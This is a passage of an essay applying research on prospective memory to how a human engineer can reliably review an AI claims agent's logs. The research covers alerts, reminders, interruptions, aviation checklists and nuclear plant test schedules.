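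On Loft and colleagues' account, such alarms should help most where the reviewer has no other reason to open the dashboard. But an email is a delivered alert only for someone who works with email open. The alarms also respond only to what they measure. When the claims agent pays a garage twice, both payments go through, so its error rate doesn't change. Relevance AI gives the example of an alarm that sounds when more than 8% of tasks fail within an hour, once at least ten tasks have run. An agent that ran only eight tasks would never set it off, even if all eight failed. The engineer still needs to read the log on Fridays for problems that no threshold would catch.

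The household result is also relevant to rules like "review the agent whenever something unusual happens". If the only sign of something unusual is on a page that nobody has a set time to open, people may follow that rule less reliably than an instruction to check it every Friday at four. This is an inference from two experiments about chores.

### Items that wait

The 20-second window is the main reason for caution. In the household task, a participant who opened the bathroom half a minute late got the same score as one who never opened it. An item in a review queue usually stays there, so the engineer can still do the check if she opens the queue late.

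How much this matters depends on how long she has to act. Suppose warnings arrive at random through an eight-hour working day, and she can stop a payment only within two hours of a warning. If she opens the queue once a day, she will see about a quarter of them in time. If she has a week to act, opening it once a week is enough. The household result therefore applies best to warnings that soon expire. For items that wait, it suggests she will act late more often than she will fail to act, unless she stops opening the queue.

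Loft and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that household scores predict everyday behavior, and they call for studies of chores that people can do at any point over a few hours. Individual scores are also very coarse because each person had only four chores of each kind. The experiments don't show that busier people miss more, either. Taking away the calculator cut the bills people finished from about 75 to 58 but didn't reliably change their performance on the chores, although other researchers have found that demanding work makes people forget more.

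Another lifelike test didn't produce a reversal. Kourtesis, Collina and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically valid examination of event-based and time-based prospective memory*, put 41 people in virtual-reality headsets for a scenario of about 70 minutes that included making breakfast and going shopping. Performance depended on how long people had to remember an intention, but not on whether the cue was a time or an event. Kourtesis and colleagues also cite an experiment in everyday settings that found no difference between cues. So the usual advantage of event cues seems unreliable outside the standard laboratory task, but the evidence that it reverses comes from one household simulation.

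Evidence from real hospital alerts shows that people can miss waiting items too. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a software error that kept some abnormal test results from reaching patients' own doctors. The doctors hadn't forgotten these results, because they had never received them. Of the affected alerts, 29.9% had no timely follow-up, compared with 5.4% after the hospital corrected the error.

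People can still miss a notice that reaches an inbox. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examines US Veterans Affairs cases, describes a clinician who received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. In another case, biopsy results went to someone on maternity leave and nobody was covering the inbox. Human reviewers could miss checks in an agent's review queue for the same reasons.

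### What interrupting people gains and costs

A randomised trial suggests that delivered alerts at least save time. In *Push-Alert Notification of Troponin Results to Physician Smartphones* (2017), some emergency doctors received the results of a blood test for heart damage on their phones, and others received no alert. The median time from the result to the decision to send a patient home was 68.5 minutes with the alert and 94.3 without it. Patients' total stay wasn't reliably shorter, and the trial didn't measure how often doctors forgot results.

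People can also respond to direct messages quickly. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, examined 53,639 dangerous laboratory results that a Chinese hospital's computer system sent straight to clinical staff. Staff acknowledged half of them within 35 seconds and about 95% within 15 minutes. But the researchers included only records with an acknowledgement time, so these figures leave out any result that everyone ignored. They also don't measure whether staff went on to treat the patient.

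In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues showed 12 hospital clinicians the same drug recommendation as a pop-up and as a sidebar link. Seven didn't quickly notice the link, including four who had already seen the pop-up. Some clinicians said they might put off a sidebar alert and then forget it. The pop-up was easy to notice, but many found it annoying, and one admitted dismissing such alerts almost unread when there were a lot of them. Blecker and colleagues add that the few studies comparing how often clinicians act on the two formats haven't consistently favoured pop-ups.

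A pop-up doesn't ensure that anyone does the task, either. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, followed an alert in seven cancer clinics that reminded staff, through both a pop-up and a passive list, to ask patients about smoking. Staff confirmed asking in only 55% of the visits where the alert fired. About 85% of those confirmations came through the pop-up, but this is weak evidence about which format works better, because staff saw the pop-up first, as soon as they opened the patient's record. If they postponed it, it came back ten minutes later or when they next opened the record.

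An alarm that came back in this way would give the engineer another cue after her Friday call about the broken release, but it would also mean more interruptions. After interviewing hospital staff and managers for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker and colleagues proposed that an alert should interrupt people only as much as its urgency warrants. One clinician they interviewed suggested leaving the list in the sidebar and showing a pop-up only if nobody has reviewed it by the end of the day, a compromise that would suit an agent's review queue.

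## Air traffic control simulations: reminders and postponed actions

Air traffic controllers face a similar question about when a reminder should appear. Suppose a controller in heavy traffic decides to hold one aircraft at a certain point on its route instead of letting it continue as usual. The aircraft won't reach that point for two minutes, and she has other aircraft to handle in the meantime. Psychologists have built a simplified version of this job that students can learn in under an hour.

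In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) had 78 students work through an air traffic control simulation. Each student watched aircraft move along their routes on a map of one sector of airspace. When an aircraft flashed on its way in, the student had 15 seconds to click on it and press A to accept it. When it flashed again on its way out, the student pressed H to hand it off to the next controller. Students also had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close together and change the altitude of one of them. Each five-minute run included 25 to 30 acceptances and handoffs and three of these conflicts.

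Once in each run, students saw a message beside one aircraft instructing them to hand it off with an arrow key instead of H. The message disappeared within ten seconds. Later the aircraft flashed, as every departing aircraft did. A student who then pressed H had forgotten the instruction.

The simulation is closer to operational work than sorting letter strings, because the display keeps changing and several jobs compete for attention. Forgetting also looks different, because a student who forgets still performs the usual action and nothing seems to be missing. The engineer would make the same kind of error if she renewed the claims agent's access every quarter, decided in May to refuse it mailbox access at the next renewal, and then clicked "renew all" in July. The students had only a few hours of practice, though, and Wilson and colleagues caution that experienced controllers recognise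 familiar traffic patterns and so have more attention to spare.

### Reminders that stay and reminders that flash

In *Designing memory aids to facilitate intentions to deviate from routine*, Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2009) asked students in an air traffic control simulation to press a different key than usual when accepting certain aircraft. A reminder that flashed when the aircraft needed accepting helped them remember. Students who had the instruction constantly in view forgot it as often as students with no reminder.

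*Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation* (Loft, Smith and Bhaskara, 2011) describes two further experiments by the same researchers. The reminders gave the details of each special aircraft and what to do with it. When the reminders flashed at the right moment, students forgot less often, and remembering the intended action interfered less with accepting routine aircraft and searching for conflicts. Presumably the students no longer had to keep checking whether a special aircraft had arrived. Reminders that didn't signal the right moment were no more effective than having no reminders.

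Shayne Loft, who also led the household experiments, is slightly more positive about ordinary aids such as sticky notes and text typed on the display. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error* reports that these aids help somewhat, but that people in air traffic control studies still forgot key tasks about 20% of the time with memory aids.

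Constant reminders had also shown little effect in an earlier air traffic simulation. Vortac, Edwards and Manning (1995), in *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory*, varied when a reminder was visible. According to McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004), in *Delaying Execution of Intentions*, a reminder that stayed visible for most of that experiment gave no benefit.

A constant reminder can work in simpler settings. In *The role of offloading intentions on future‑oriented thinking*, Dupre et al. (2023) kept the categories that people had to respond to at the top of the screen. People remembered better with this list, especially when they had more to remember. I suspect the list mainly helped them remember *what* to respond to, whereas the students handling aircraft generally knew their instruction but failed to think of it in time. Those students may also have been too busy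 to reread a message that never changed.

If the engineer sticks a note on her monitor in May about refusing mailbox access, she will probably have stopped noticing it by July. The note would work better on the renewal form, next to the button she will click.

### Longer delays and interruptions

Wilson and colleagues also varied whether students had to remember the arrow key for 37, 77 or 117 seconds. In half of the runs, they replaced the sector for 27 seconds with a different one, which had its own aircraft and conflicts. Students forgot more often after longer delays, but the interruption made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect was close to zero, and the margin of error includes an increase of about a quarter in the odds of forgetting but rules out a doubling. It also didn't matter whether the interruption came soon after the instruction or just before the handoff.

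But when asked which task the interruption had made most difficult, 70% of the students named the special handoff. A company that surveys its reviewers about what makes them forget could be misled in the same way.

Even students who remembered the special handoff did worse at their other tasks while they had it to remember. They missed 18% of conflicts, compared with 12% when they had no special handoff to remember, and were slightly slower at routine handoffs. The engineer's other work might suffer similarly while she has to remember a check she has put off for a minute or two.

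In an earlier simulation, Stone, Dismukes and Remington found no extra forgetting when the delay rose from one minute to five. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had several postponed actions at once, and each new instruction reminded them of the others.

### Actions postponed for a few seconds

McDaniel and colleagues describe a friend who was flying a light aircraft on instruments while a controller guided him towards the runway. Just as the controller would normally have cleared him to turn onto the final approach, another aircraft declared an emergency. The controller dealt with the emergency and forgot to clear the turn, leaving the friend flying across the approach path towards mountains.

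*Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 2003) tested how well people remember an action they have to postpone while busy. Forty students did a series of one-minute tasks, such as trivia questions and arithmetic. Occasionally the screen turned red for a second, which meant that they should press the slash key, but only after the current task had ended. The task ended 5, 15 or 40 seconds later. During the delay, half of the students also had to listen to a stream of digits and press a counter whenever they heard two odd digits in a row.

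Students without the digits remembered to press the key 92% of the time, and those with the digits 76%, even though the intentions were less than a minute old. They forgot no more often after 40 seconds than after five. Everyone could say afterwards what the red screen had meant, so they hadn't forgotten the instruction itself. They had a full minute to press the key, but 95% of the presses came in the first five seconds, so students who didn't remember as soon as the task changed rarely remembered at all.

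During some of the 40-second delays, the students had to stop for 15 seconds to compare patterns in a paper folder. McDaniel and colleagues repeated this with interruptions of 10 and 20 seconds, then ran a second experiment in which some students had a reminder. After the red screen, a blue dot less than a centimetre wide stayed in the corner of the display until just after the task changed. The researchers told these students that the dot would help them remember but wouldn't show them when to act. The total delay was always 40 seconds, so the interruptions didn't make anyone wait longer. The table gives the share of key presses that students remembered.

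| Experiment | No interruption | Interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein and colleagues, without digits | 90% | 58% |
| Einstein and colleagues, with digits | 75% | 70% |
| McDaniel and colleagues, first experiment | 85% | 66% |
| McDaniel and colleagues, second experiment, no dot | 94% | 79% |
| McDaniel and colleagues, second experiment, blue dot | 94% | 96% |

(Einstein and colleagues also give a combined figure of 55% after an interruption, which can't be right if their two separate figures are.)

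In the experiments, interruptions did the harm rather than the length of the wait, and 10-second interruptions did about as much as 20-second ones. People would expect a longer wait to matter more. McDaniel and colleagues asked 34 other students to imagine thinking of an addition to an earlier exam answer while still writing the current one. These students expected to remember it 90% of the time if they had 5 seconds of writing left, but only 63% if they had 40.

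Interruptions mattered here but not in the air traffic simulation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that seeing the original sector again reminded their students of the special handoff. The aircraft was still there, and the students may have linked the instruction to its position on the map. After the red screen disappeared, students had no such cue unless they had a blue dot. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in other ways. For example, Wilson and colleagues' students had much more practice, and their interruption closely resembled their main task.

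Trying harder to remember didn't seem to help. Einstein and colleagues told some students to keep rehearsing the phrase "task change—press key", and these students remembered 76% of the time, compared with 84% for those without this advice. In another experiment, some students pictured the task changing and themselves pressing the key. They remembered 81% of the time, compared with 85% for the rest. Chance could explain both differences. Each experiment had so few students that it had less than a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so the advice may still have some value, but I wouldn't want a review to depend on it.

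### An alert dismissed during an outage

Suppose a warning about the claims agent reaches the engineer at 10:40, while she is trying to get the claims website running again. She reads it, sees that she will need half an hour with the log, and dismisses it, meaning to come back when the site is up. Much like a student who has just seen the red screen, she has understood the signal but can't act on it yet. When the site comes back, nothing about that moment will remind her of the agent.

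The percentages don't apply to her, because an outage lasts hours while the experiments lasted seconds, and because a late reading would still be useful. I'd put more trust in the comparison between having a visible sign of the intention and having none.

In McDaniel and colleagues' second experiment, students without a dot missed about 10 of their 48 chances to press the key after an interruption, while those with a dot missed 2. The dot didn't slow their work on the patterns. So an alert that shrinks to a small marker on a reviewer's screen could work better than one that disappears, without slowing the review.

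But the marker has to stay unusual. The blue dot was on the screen for only 4 of the experiment's 32 minutes, and McDaniel and colleagues think this helped people notice it. They contrast it with the reminder in the older air traffic simulation, which was visible most of the time. A badge that has shown unread items since the spring is more like that older reminder. For the marker to work, the engineer needs to clear it after each check, and the company needs to keep trivial warnings from triggering it.

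The alert could also reappear later. The flashing reminders are the best evidence for this, but the simulation was programmed to flash them when the student could act. An ordinary snooze button isn't linked to the outage. If she snoozes the alert for ten minutes at a time during a two-hour outage, it will interrupt her about a dozen times, and at some point she may dismiss it for good. It would make more sense for the alert to reappear when someone marks the outage as resolved in the company's incident system.

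None of these experiments compared a snoozed alert with one tied to the end of an interruption, so this is an inference. People also forget to close incidents. I would therefore keep the small marker on the screen and have the alert return at a fixed time, such as four o'clock, whether or not the incident has been closed.

### Leaving the intention outside memory

Even without a better alert, the engineer could add "read the agent's log" to the bottom of her outage checklist before dismissing the warning. Psychologists call this intention offloading, which means storing an intention in something outside the mind that will prompt the action later. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) give phone alerts, diaries and strategically placed objects as examples in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*.

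Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, studied when people choose to set up external reminders. Participants dragged ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box. Before starting, they learned that one or three of the circles had to go somewhere else, such as circle 3 to the top. They could remember this, or they could immediately move circle 3 near the top so that its position would remind them when its turn came.

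People set these reminders more often when they had three special circles to remember than when they had one, and more often when an arithmetic question interrupted them. The interruption made participants forget more in another experiment, where they couldn't move circles early, but it had no detectable effect on accuracy when they could. So people seem to have anticipated the difficulty and made up for it. This was true on average, but most individuals either set a reminder nearly every time or hardly ever did. A company therefore can't assume that a particular reviewer will write things down because the day is busy.

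In a harder version of the task, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Reminders are likely to help less at work than these figures suggest, because the task had more instructions than most people could hold in mind, and the circle's position showed them exactly what to do at the moment they had to do it. The two-day email test, in which some students with an alarm still missed the time window, is a better guide for the engineer.

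Confidence strongly influences who sets a reminder. Gilbert and colleagues describe one experiment in which people's confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered, yet the less confident still set more reminders. In another study, older adults were overconfident, and letting them set reminders didn't make up for their poorer memory. Reviewers of AI agents may also be prone to overconfidence, since they may never find out that they forgot to read a log.

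Feedback may help with this. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) asked people to predict how well they would remember and then told them how they had done. After five rounds, people judged their memory more accurately and made better choices about when to use reminders. In a second experiment with 416 people, prediction without feedback didn't help. The benefit isn't certain, because similar training in an earlier study improved people's predictions but not their choices. For reviewers, the equivalent would be a regular list of the checks they missed.

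Most participants in this line of research use reminders more than the scoring justifies. They earn ten points for each circle they remember unaided and fewer for each one they remember with a reminder. Someone who remembers 60% unaided and everything with reminders should therefore use a reminder only if a circle remembered with one earns more than six points. People often use reminders that earn less, partly because they underrate their memory and partly to avoid effort. The engineer's alarm takes a few seconds to set, and a missed check could let an error run for months, so I doubt that she could set too many reminders for the checks themselves, though she could easily have too many alerts about other things.

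### When a trusted reminder fails

The more serious worry is that she will stop remembering for herself. People might keep the intention in mind and use the reminder as a backup, or they might rely on it instead of their own memory. Dupre and Ball tested this with 320 students whose reminders were reliable all of the time, half of the time or never. They interrupted the students at intervals to ask what was on their minds.

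In the first session, reminders improved performance and students kept thinking about the task, as they would if the reminder were only a backup. By the second session, students with fully reliable reminders thought about it less and paid more attention to their other work. When the researchers then withdrew the reminders without warning, these students did worse than students who had never had a reminder.

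Gilbert and colleagues, by contrast, describe an experiment in which earlier use of reminders didn't harm people's unaided memory shortly afterwards. The two results may be compatible. People who know that a reminder is gone can start remembering for themselves again, but Dupre and Ball's students had no reason to do so.

The engineer's biggest risk is that the reminder stops coming, because she is unlikely to notice its absence. For example, the Friday alarm might belong to a shared calendar that disappears when a colleague leaves, or a new mail filter might move the message to a folder she never opens. A second reminder in the same calendar would fail along with the first. It would be safer for a separate system to contact her manager if nobody has marked the log as read by Monday noon.

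Even without that safeguard, the alarm is worth keeping despite the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she reads the log on time in 60% of weeks if she has never had an alarm, 90% when a trusted alarm sounds, and 40% when it unexpectedly fails. If it fails in one week out of fifty, she will still be on time in 89% of weeks. She would be better off without it only if it failed in more than three weeks out of five, and at that rate she would no longer trust it.

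## Airline cockpits: routine checks that skilled crews omit

The students in the air traffic simulations had at most a few hours of practice. Airline pilots carry out the same procedures thousands of times, with a manual, a checklist and a second pilot to help them, but they sometimes leave out a step. In *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, Dismukes describes the crash of a Boeing 727 at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988. The crew were running their checklists in a long queue for take-off when the controller unexpectedly sent them past the other aircraft to the runway. The flight engineer read out the item for the flaps, the wing surfaces that give a large aircraft enough lift to climb. The first officer quickly answered that they were at 15 degrees, but nobody had set them. A warning system that should have alerted the crew also failed, and 14 people died.

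Crew error caused or contributed to 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. In five of them, according to Dismukes, experienced pilots had forgotten a simple routine step, and neither the other pilot nor the checklist caught the omission.

### What the NASA studies can show

Dismukes and his colleagues at NASA drew on three studies. For the first, one researcher sat behind the pilots and took notes on 60 ordinary Boeing 737 flights, with 36 crews from two airlines. Two others took part in an airline's simulator training, and the team also studied the manuals pilots follow at each stage of a flight. For the second, they examined the official reports on 19 major US airline accidents between 1991 and 2001 in which crew error played a central role. For the third, they used reports that pilots voluntarily sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

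The 60 flights showed how pilots organise their work, but produced too few errors to analyse. Accident flights contain plenty of errors but are very unusual. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, note that most accidents of this kind happened when several problems coincided.

The voluntary reports are the best source of examples. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) read 1,299 airline reports, a random fifth of those from 2001, and found memory failures in 105. Of these, 30 involved controllers or maintenance staff and 75 involved pilots. In 74 of the pilot cases, the pilots failed to remember an intention at the right time. In the other, the crew remembered another aircraft's clearance instead of their own.

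Pilots may forget information more often than the figure of 74 out of 75 suggests. Reporting an error gives them immunity from prosecution for it, so they have most reason to report errors that could get them into trouble. A pilot who forgets a radio frequency can look it up on a chart and is unlikely to file a report about it.

The reports also can't show what fraction of checks pilots forget, because nobody counts the checks they remember, and a pilot who never notices an omission can't report it. A company that asked its reviewers to report missed log audits would likewise learn how people miss them but not how often.

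### Five situations in which people forget

Dismukes used the three studies to identify five situations in which pilots must remember to act. The table gives a real case of each, with an invented equivalent for the engineer who looks after the claims agent. The wheels-up landing and the hospital case come from Dismukes, and the others come from reports that Nowinski and colleagues quote.

| Situation | Real case | Equivalent for the engineer |
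| --- | --- | --- |
| A one-off task | A pilot turned on two pumps to use up some fuel and started a clock to time them. The clock had no alarm, and the pilot next looked up just as the tank reached zero. | She means to check a new refund rule after its first day in use. |
| A habitual task | An airline captain landed his private aircraft without lowering the wheels. | She reads the agent's log every Friday. |
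| An unusual action in place of a habitual one | A crew that flew the same route three or four times a week followed it as usual, forgetting that they had received a change. | She means to refuse a permission that she normally renews. |
| An interrupted task | A hospital technician was preparing an intravenous drip when a colleague called for help. The technician then forgot to add sodium chloride, and the patient became seriously ill. | She takes a call halfway through the log and never reads the rest. |
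| Watching one thing while doing another | A first officer was looking for a switch after an instrument failed, and the crew flew through their assigned altitude. | She fixes a bug and forgets to look at the dashboard. |

Nowinski and colleagues sorted the 74 reports by main cause. In 27 reports, the pilots lacked an adequate cue. In 19 they failed to keep monitoring something, in 14 a habit took over, and in 14 they had never properly formed the intention. Many reports fitted more than one group, so these numbers depend on the researchers' judgement.

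### How one step prompts the next

Pilots lower the wheels before landing out of habit, without deciding to beforehand. In a well-practised sequence, finishing one step brings the next to mind. This makes habits very reliable as long as the sequence stays the same.

Dismukes gives the example of an airline where the captain calls for the flaps straight after the checklist for starting the engines, before the aircraft moves. If there is slush on the ground, the crew wait until they reach the runway, so that the wheels don't throw slush onto the flaps. By then, some time has passed since they finished the checklist, and the view outside has changed. Postponing the flaps turns a habit into a one-off task, but the crew may not realise this and may do nothing to remind themselves.

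The captain who landed with his wheels up missed a habitual step, not one he had postponed. By his own account, he had fallen into the habit of lowering the wheels when the runway passed under his wing. This time he made a rare straight-in approach, so he never got that cue.

Thirteen of the 74 reports describe landings without clearance. In all but one, the crew forgot to switch their radio to the control tower's frequency. Normally the approach controller tells them to switch immediately, but in the cases that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told them to switch at a later point. Most crews noticed the mistake soon after landing, when they went to change frequency again and found the radio still on the old one.

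The engineer could similarly catch a missed audit if a later part of her routine depended on the audit. For example, if her Monday report to the claims department had a space for findings from the log, she would notice when writing it that she had none to enter.

Dismukes also describes an experiment on why people forget to return to interrupted work. Participants answered 20 blocks of exam-style questions, and a different set of questions suddenly interrupted five of the blocks. After each interruption, participants had to remember to press a key to return to the unfinished block, and they did so 48% of the time.

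The rate at which people returned to the interrupted task rose to 65% when the interruption began with a four-second pause, whether the screen was blank or showed a reminder to return. It rose to 88% when people had about ten seconds, instead of two and a half, between the interruption and the next block. In a second experiment, adding the message "End of interruption" raised the rate from 52% to 88%.

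This gives some support for showing a postponed alert again when someone marks an outage as resolved. The engineer would probably benefit less than these participants, who had only one unfinished task to return to.

### Believing that a check is already done

Repetition can also make people think they have done something when they haven't. Dismukes suspects that pilots sometimes remember starting a step, or completing it on an earlier flight, and mistake this for a memory of completing it today. In his 2010 review, he describes a crew that set the flaps on the way to the runway, returned to the ramp for a repair, and then took off without setting them again, and everyone on board died. The crew may have remembered setting the flaps the first time, but there is no way to know.

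Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1998), in *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging*, devised an experiment to study this problem in routine tasks such as taking medication. People had to perform an action exactly once in each of 11 periods while doing other things. Both young and older adults made few errors when they had one main activity. When they also had to monitor a series of digits, older adults were more likely than younger ones to repeat the action, and more likely to omit it and report that they had done it.

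In *Repetition Errors in Habitual Prospective Memory*, McDaniel, Bugg and colleagues (2009) used a similar procedure with 31 students and 57 adults aged 66 to 88. Participants had to press a key once in every three-minute period, but not in the first 30 seconds. In the later periods, older adults repeated the key press about one time in six, compared with at most one in 25 for students. Telling them not to press if they were unsure didn't reduce the repeats. But another group of older adults had to put one hand on their head while pressing the key, and they repeated it only 3% to 9% of the time in the later periods.

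The engineer wastes some time by repeating an audit, but leaves the log unread after falsely remembering one. The experiments suggest that people of working age seldom make either error, at least over a dozen repetitions in an hour. They are weaker evidence about someone who has read hundreds of similar logs. Dismukes points out that experiments haven't examined habits as ingrained as those of experts.

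The engineer could make each audit more memorable by writing a dated sentence about something particular to that day's log. This may not work for everyone, since McDaniel and colleagues cite another experiment in which a more elaborate action left older adults more confused about what they had done. Even then, she could look for the sentence instead of trusting her memory.

### A daily log that almost never contains a problem

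Suppose the company asks the engineer to read the log every morning instead of every Friday. She gets used to reading it straight after her email. One Tuesday the claims website is down when she arrives, so she skips her email, which normally reminds her to read the log. By lunchtime she may feel sure that she has read it, because she read it on all the previous mornings.

That false belief would do more harm than ordinary forgetting, because she could catch up on a forgotten log on Wednesday but won't go back to one she thinks she has read.

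She may also gradually look less carefully, or stop looking at all. In a flight simulation that Dismukes describes, pilots spent much more time looking out for other aircraft once some had appeared on conflicting paths. Within minutes of the last one, they were looking out only slightly more than before the first appeared. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots' checking habits also erode slowly, because usually nothing goes wrong when they skip a check.

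The engineer would probably learn little from her own omissions. If, to use made-up numbers, the log contains a serious problem on two of the year's 250 working days and she skips ten days at random, there is a 92% chance that she will read the log on both of those days. Her omissions will then seem harmless to her, and to her manager if anyone counts them.

Dismukes and Berman recommend giving pilots detailed feedback on their checking. A company could do this for log audits by occasionally planting a harmless test entry and telling the reviewer afterwards whether she found it. The test entries would also give her a reason to expect something in the log, though no one in these studies tried using them.

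### Checklists that pilots complete without looking

Airlines rely on checklists to catch forgotten steps. Typically, one pilot reads out an item and the other looks at the control and gives a set answer. But pilots have to remember to start the checklist, and crews have crashed after forgetting to begin or resume one.

Dismukes and Berman studied checklist use on a different set of 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit and noted every deviation from written procedures that he could see, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, 194 of which involved checklists.

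In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said a setting was correct when it wasn't. One captain answered "On" for a system that was off. In another 17 cases, a pilot recited the checklist from memory. Pilots failed to call for a checklist 13 times, but the other pilot suggested it in 10 of those cases.

Pilots nearly always followed the procedure. Dismukes and Berman counted several possible errors for each item and estimate that pilots made well under 1% of them. Dividing the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight by the 197 challenges and responses in one airline's checklists gives a cruder, higher figure of about 1.6%.

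The second pilot was not a reliable safeguard. Crews corrected only 14% of the checklist deviations and only one of 113 cases in which a pilot skipped a required verification, such as confirming a new altitude setting. Captains caught 28% of the errors that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12% of captains' errors. First officers may have noticed fewer errors or been reluctant to correct a superior. A company that has a junior colleague countersign the engineer's audits could have the same problem.

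These figures are approximate because only one observer was on each flight, and he judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. The pilots also knew he was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Some pilots may look at a control and not notice that it is wrong. They set it a few minutes earlier and have found it correct on almost every previous flight, so they expect it to be correct. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over a panel of six switches and two dials. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one of the dials and answers "Set".

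A real crew made a similar mistake on a Helios Airways flight in 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed the wrong setting while preparing the aircraft and again during two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

A ticked "log reviewed" box is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the log. Dismukes and Berman advise airlines to avoid checklist items that cover several things, and to specify an answer for each part. The engineer's form could ask for the largest payment of the day and the number of garages that the agent paid more than once. Because these figures change, she would have to open the log to answer, though she could still copy them without thinking.

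### Tying a check to another step

Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they are cleared to land, so that the switch will later remind them that they have clearance. This helps only if they look at the switch before touching down. Berman observed one pilot who always checked it at 500 feet, which he and Dismukes consider much more effective. Only one pilot was observed doing this, but the habit resembles what the office worker did in the badge experiment, who remembered a timed task better after tying it to a daily event.

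The captain who landed with his wheels up had also tied a check to another step. His mistake shows that the other step needs to happen every time the check is due, even on unusual days. Email is a poor choice for the engineer if she ignores it during an outage. If she has to release the agent's payments each day, she could read the log just before releasing them, because people would soon complain if she forgot.

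Psychologists call this kind of plan an implementation intention, or an if-then plan. The engineer might decide, "If I am about to release the payments, then I will read the log first." In some studies Dismukes reviewed, such plans made people two to four times as likely to remember everyday tasks, although laboratory results are mixed.

Meta-analyses suggest a more modest benefit. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, pooled 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found an average improvement of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). At that size, the average child with a plan does better than about 62% of children without one.

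Estimates for adults vary. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (2021) cites an early average effect of 0.65 across several kinds of goal. It also cites a review of health behaviour in which effects were 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively, but 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own. For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026) lists successive estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. Correcting the last for publication bias reduced it to 0.12. All three estimates included some plans that weren't strictly in if-then form.

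Most of these results concern reaching a goal, which takes motivation as well as memory, so we can't use them to estimate how many forgotten audits a plan would prevent. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* (Koo, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) describes the longer-term effects in older adults as "not well-understood".

A plan also fails if its cue never appears. In the diary study by Holbrook and Dismukes, the eight participants chose a specific cue for 22 of their intentions. They came across the cue in only 14 of those cases, and remembered what they meant to do in eight. The participants didn't record a representative sample of their intentions, so the proportions may differ in ordinary life.

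An if-then plan takes the engineer a minute to make, so it is worth trying even if the benefit is small. She should also keep her alarm, given how much one helped the students in the email experiment.

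## Nuclear plants: scheduled safety tests and the rules for missed ones

Pilots who omit a step may never find out. Staff at US nuclear plants also miss routine checks, but they have written rules for what to do once someone notices a missed one.

A nuclear plant has pumps, valves and generators that stand idle most of the time but must work immediately in an accident. They can fail while idle, for example through corrosion, without anyone noticing. Most surveillance tests exist to find such failures so that staff can repair the equipment before they need it, as Skay (2002) explains in *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2*. Skay worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants.

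Each plant's licence says which tests its staff must do and when. The NRC publishes standard versions of these rules for different reactor designs, such as the *Westinghouse STS*. Most tests in the Westinghouse version are time-based, such as a check of an instrument's readings every 12 hours. Others depend on what the plant is doing. For instance, after each refuelling, staff must compare the reactor core's behaviour with predictions before they return the plant to power. Some tests combine the two, such as a flow check due within 12 hours of the reactor reaching 25% power and every 24 hours after that.

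Operators generally can't move the plant into a new operating mode, as they do when going from shutdown towards full power, until the tests required for that mode are up to date. A forgotten test should therefore hold up the start-up, which gives someone a reason to look for it.

### The rules for a late test

Suppose staff must test a pump every 31 days and last tested it at noon on 1 March. They forget the next test, and a supervisor discovers this on 20 April.

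| Time | What the rules require |
| --- | --- |
| Noon, 1 April | The next test is due |
| Early on 9 April | The grace period ends, at 1.25 times the interval |
| Noon, 20 April | The supervisor discovers the missed test, and a delay period begins |
| Noon, 21 April | Staff need a risk evaluation to delay the test any further |
| Noon, 21 May | The delay period ends, and staff must treat the pump as out of service if they still haven't tested it |

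A test within the grace period counts as on time. The next interval starts on the day staff actually do the test, so staff who always used the full grace period would do a monthly test about nine times a year instead of twelve. The NRC doesn't intend plants to use the grace period this way.

The delay period lasts 24 hours or one full interval, whichever is longer. Staff can use it only if they have good reason to expect the equipment to pass. The NRC's *AP1000 STS*, which covers another reactor design, adds that staff should do the test at the first reasonable opportunity. They must also enter every missed test in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording and following up on problems.

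Staff must also treat the pump as out of service if it fails the test. The next step depends on the equipment. In one example in the Westinghouse rules, staff have seven days to get a pump working again. If they can't, they must shut the reactor down within six hours and finish cooling it within 36.

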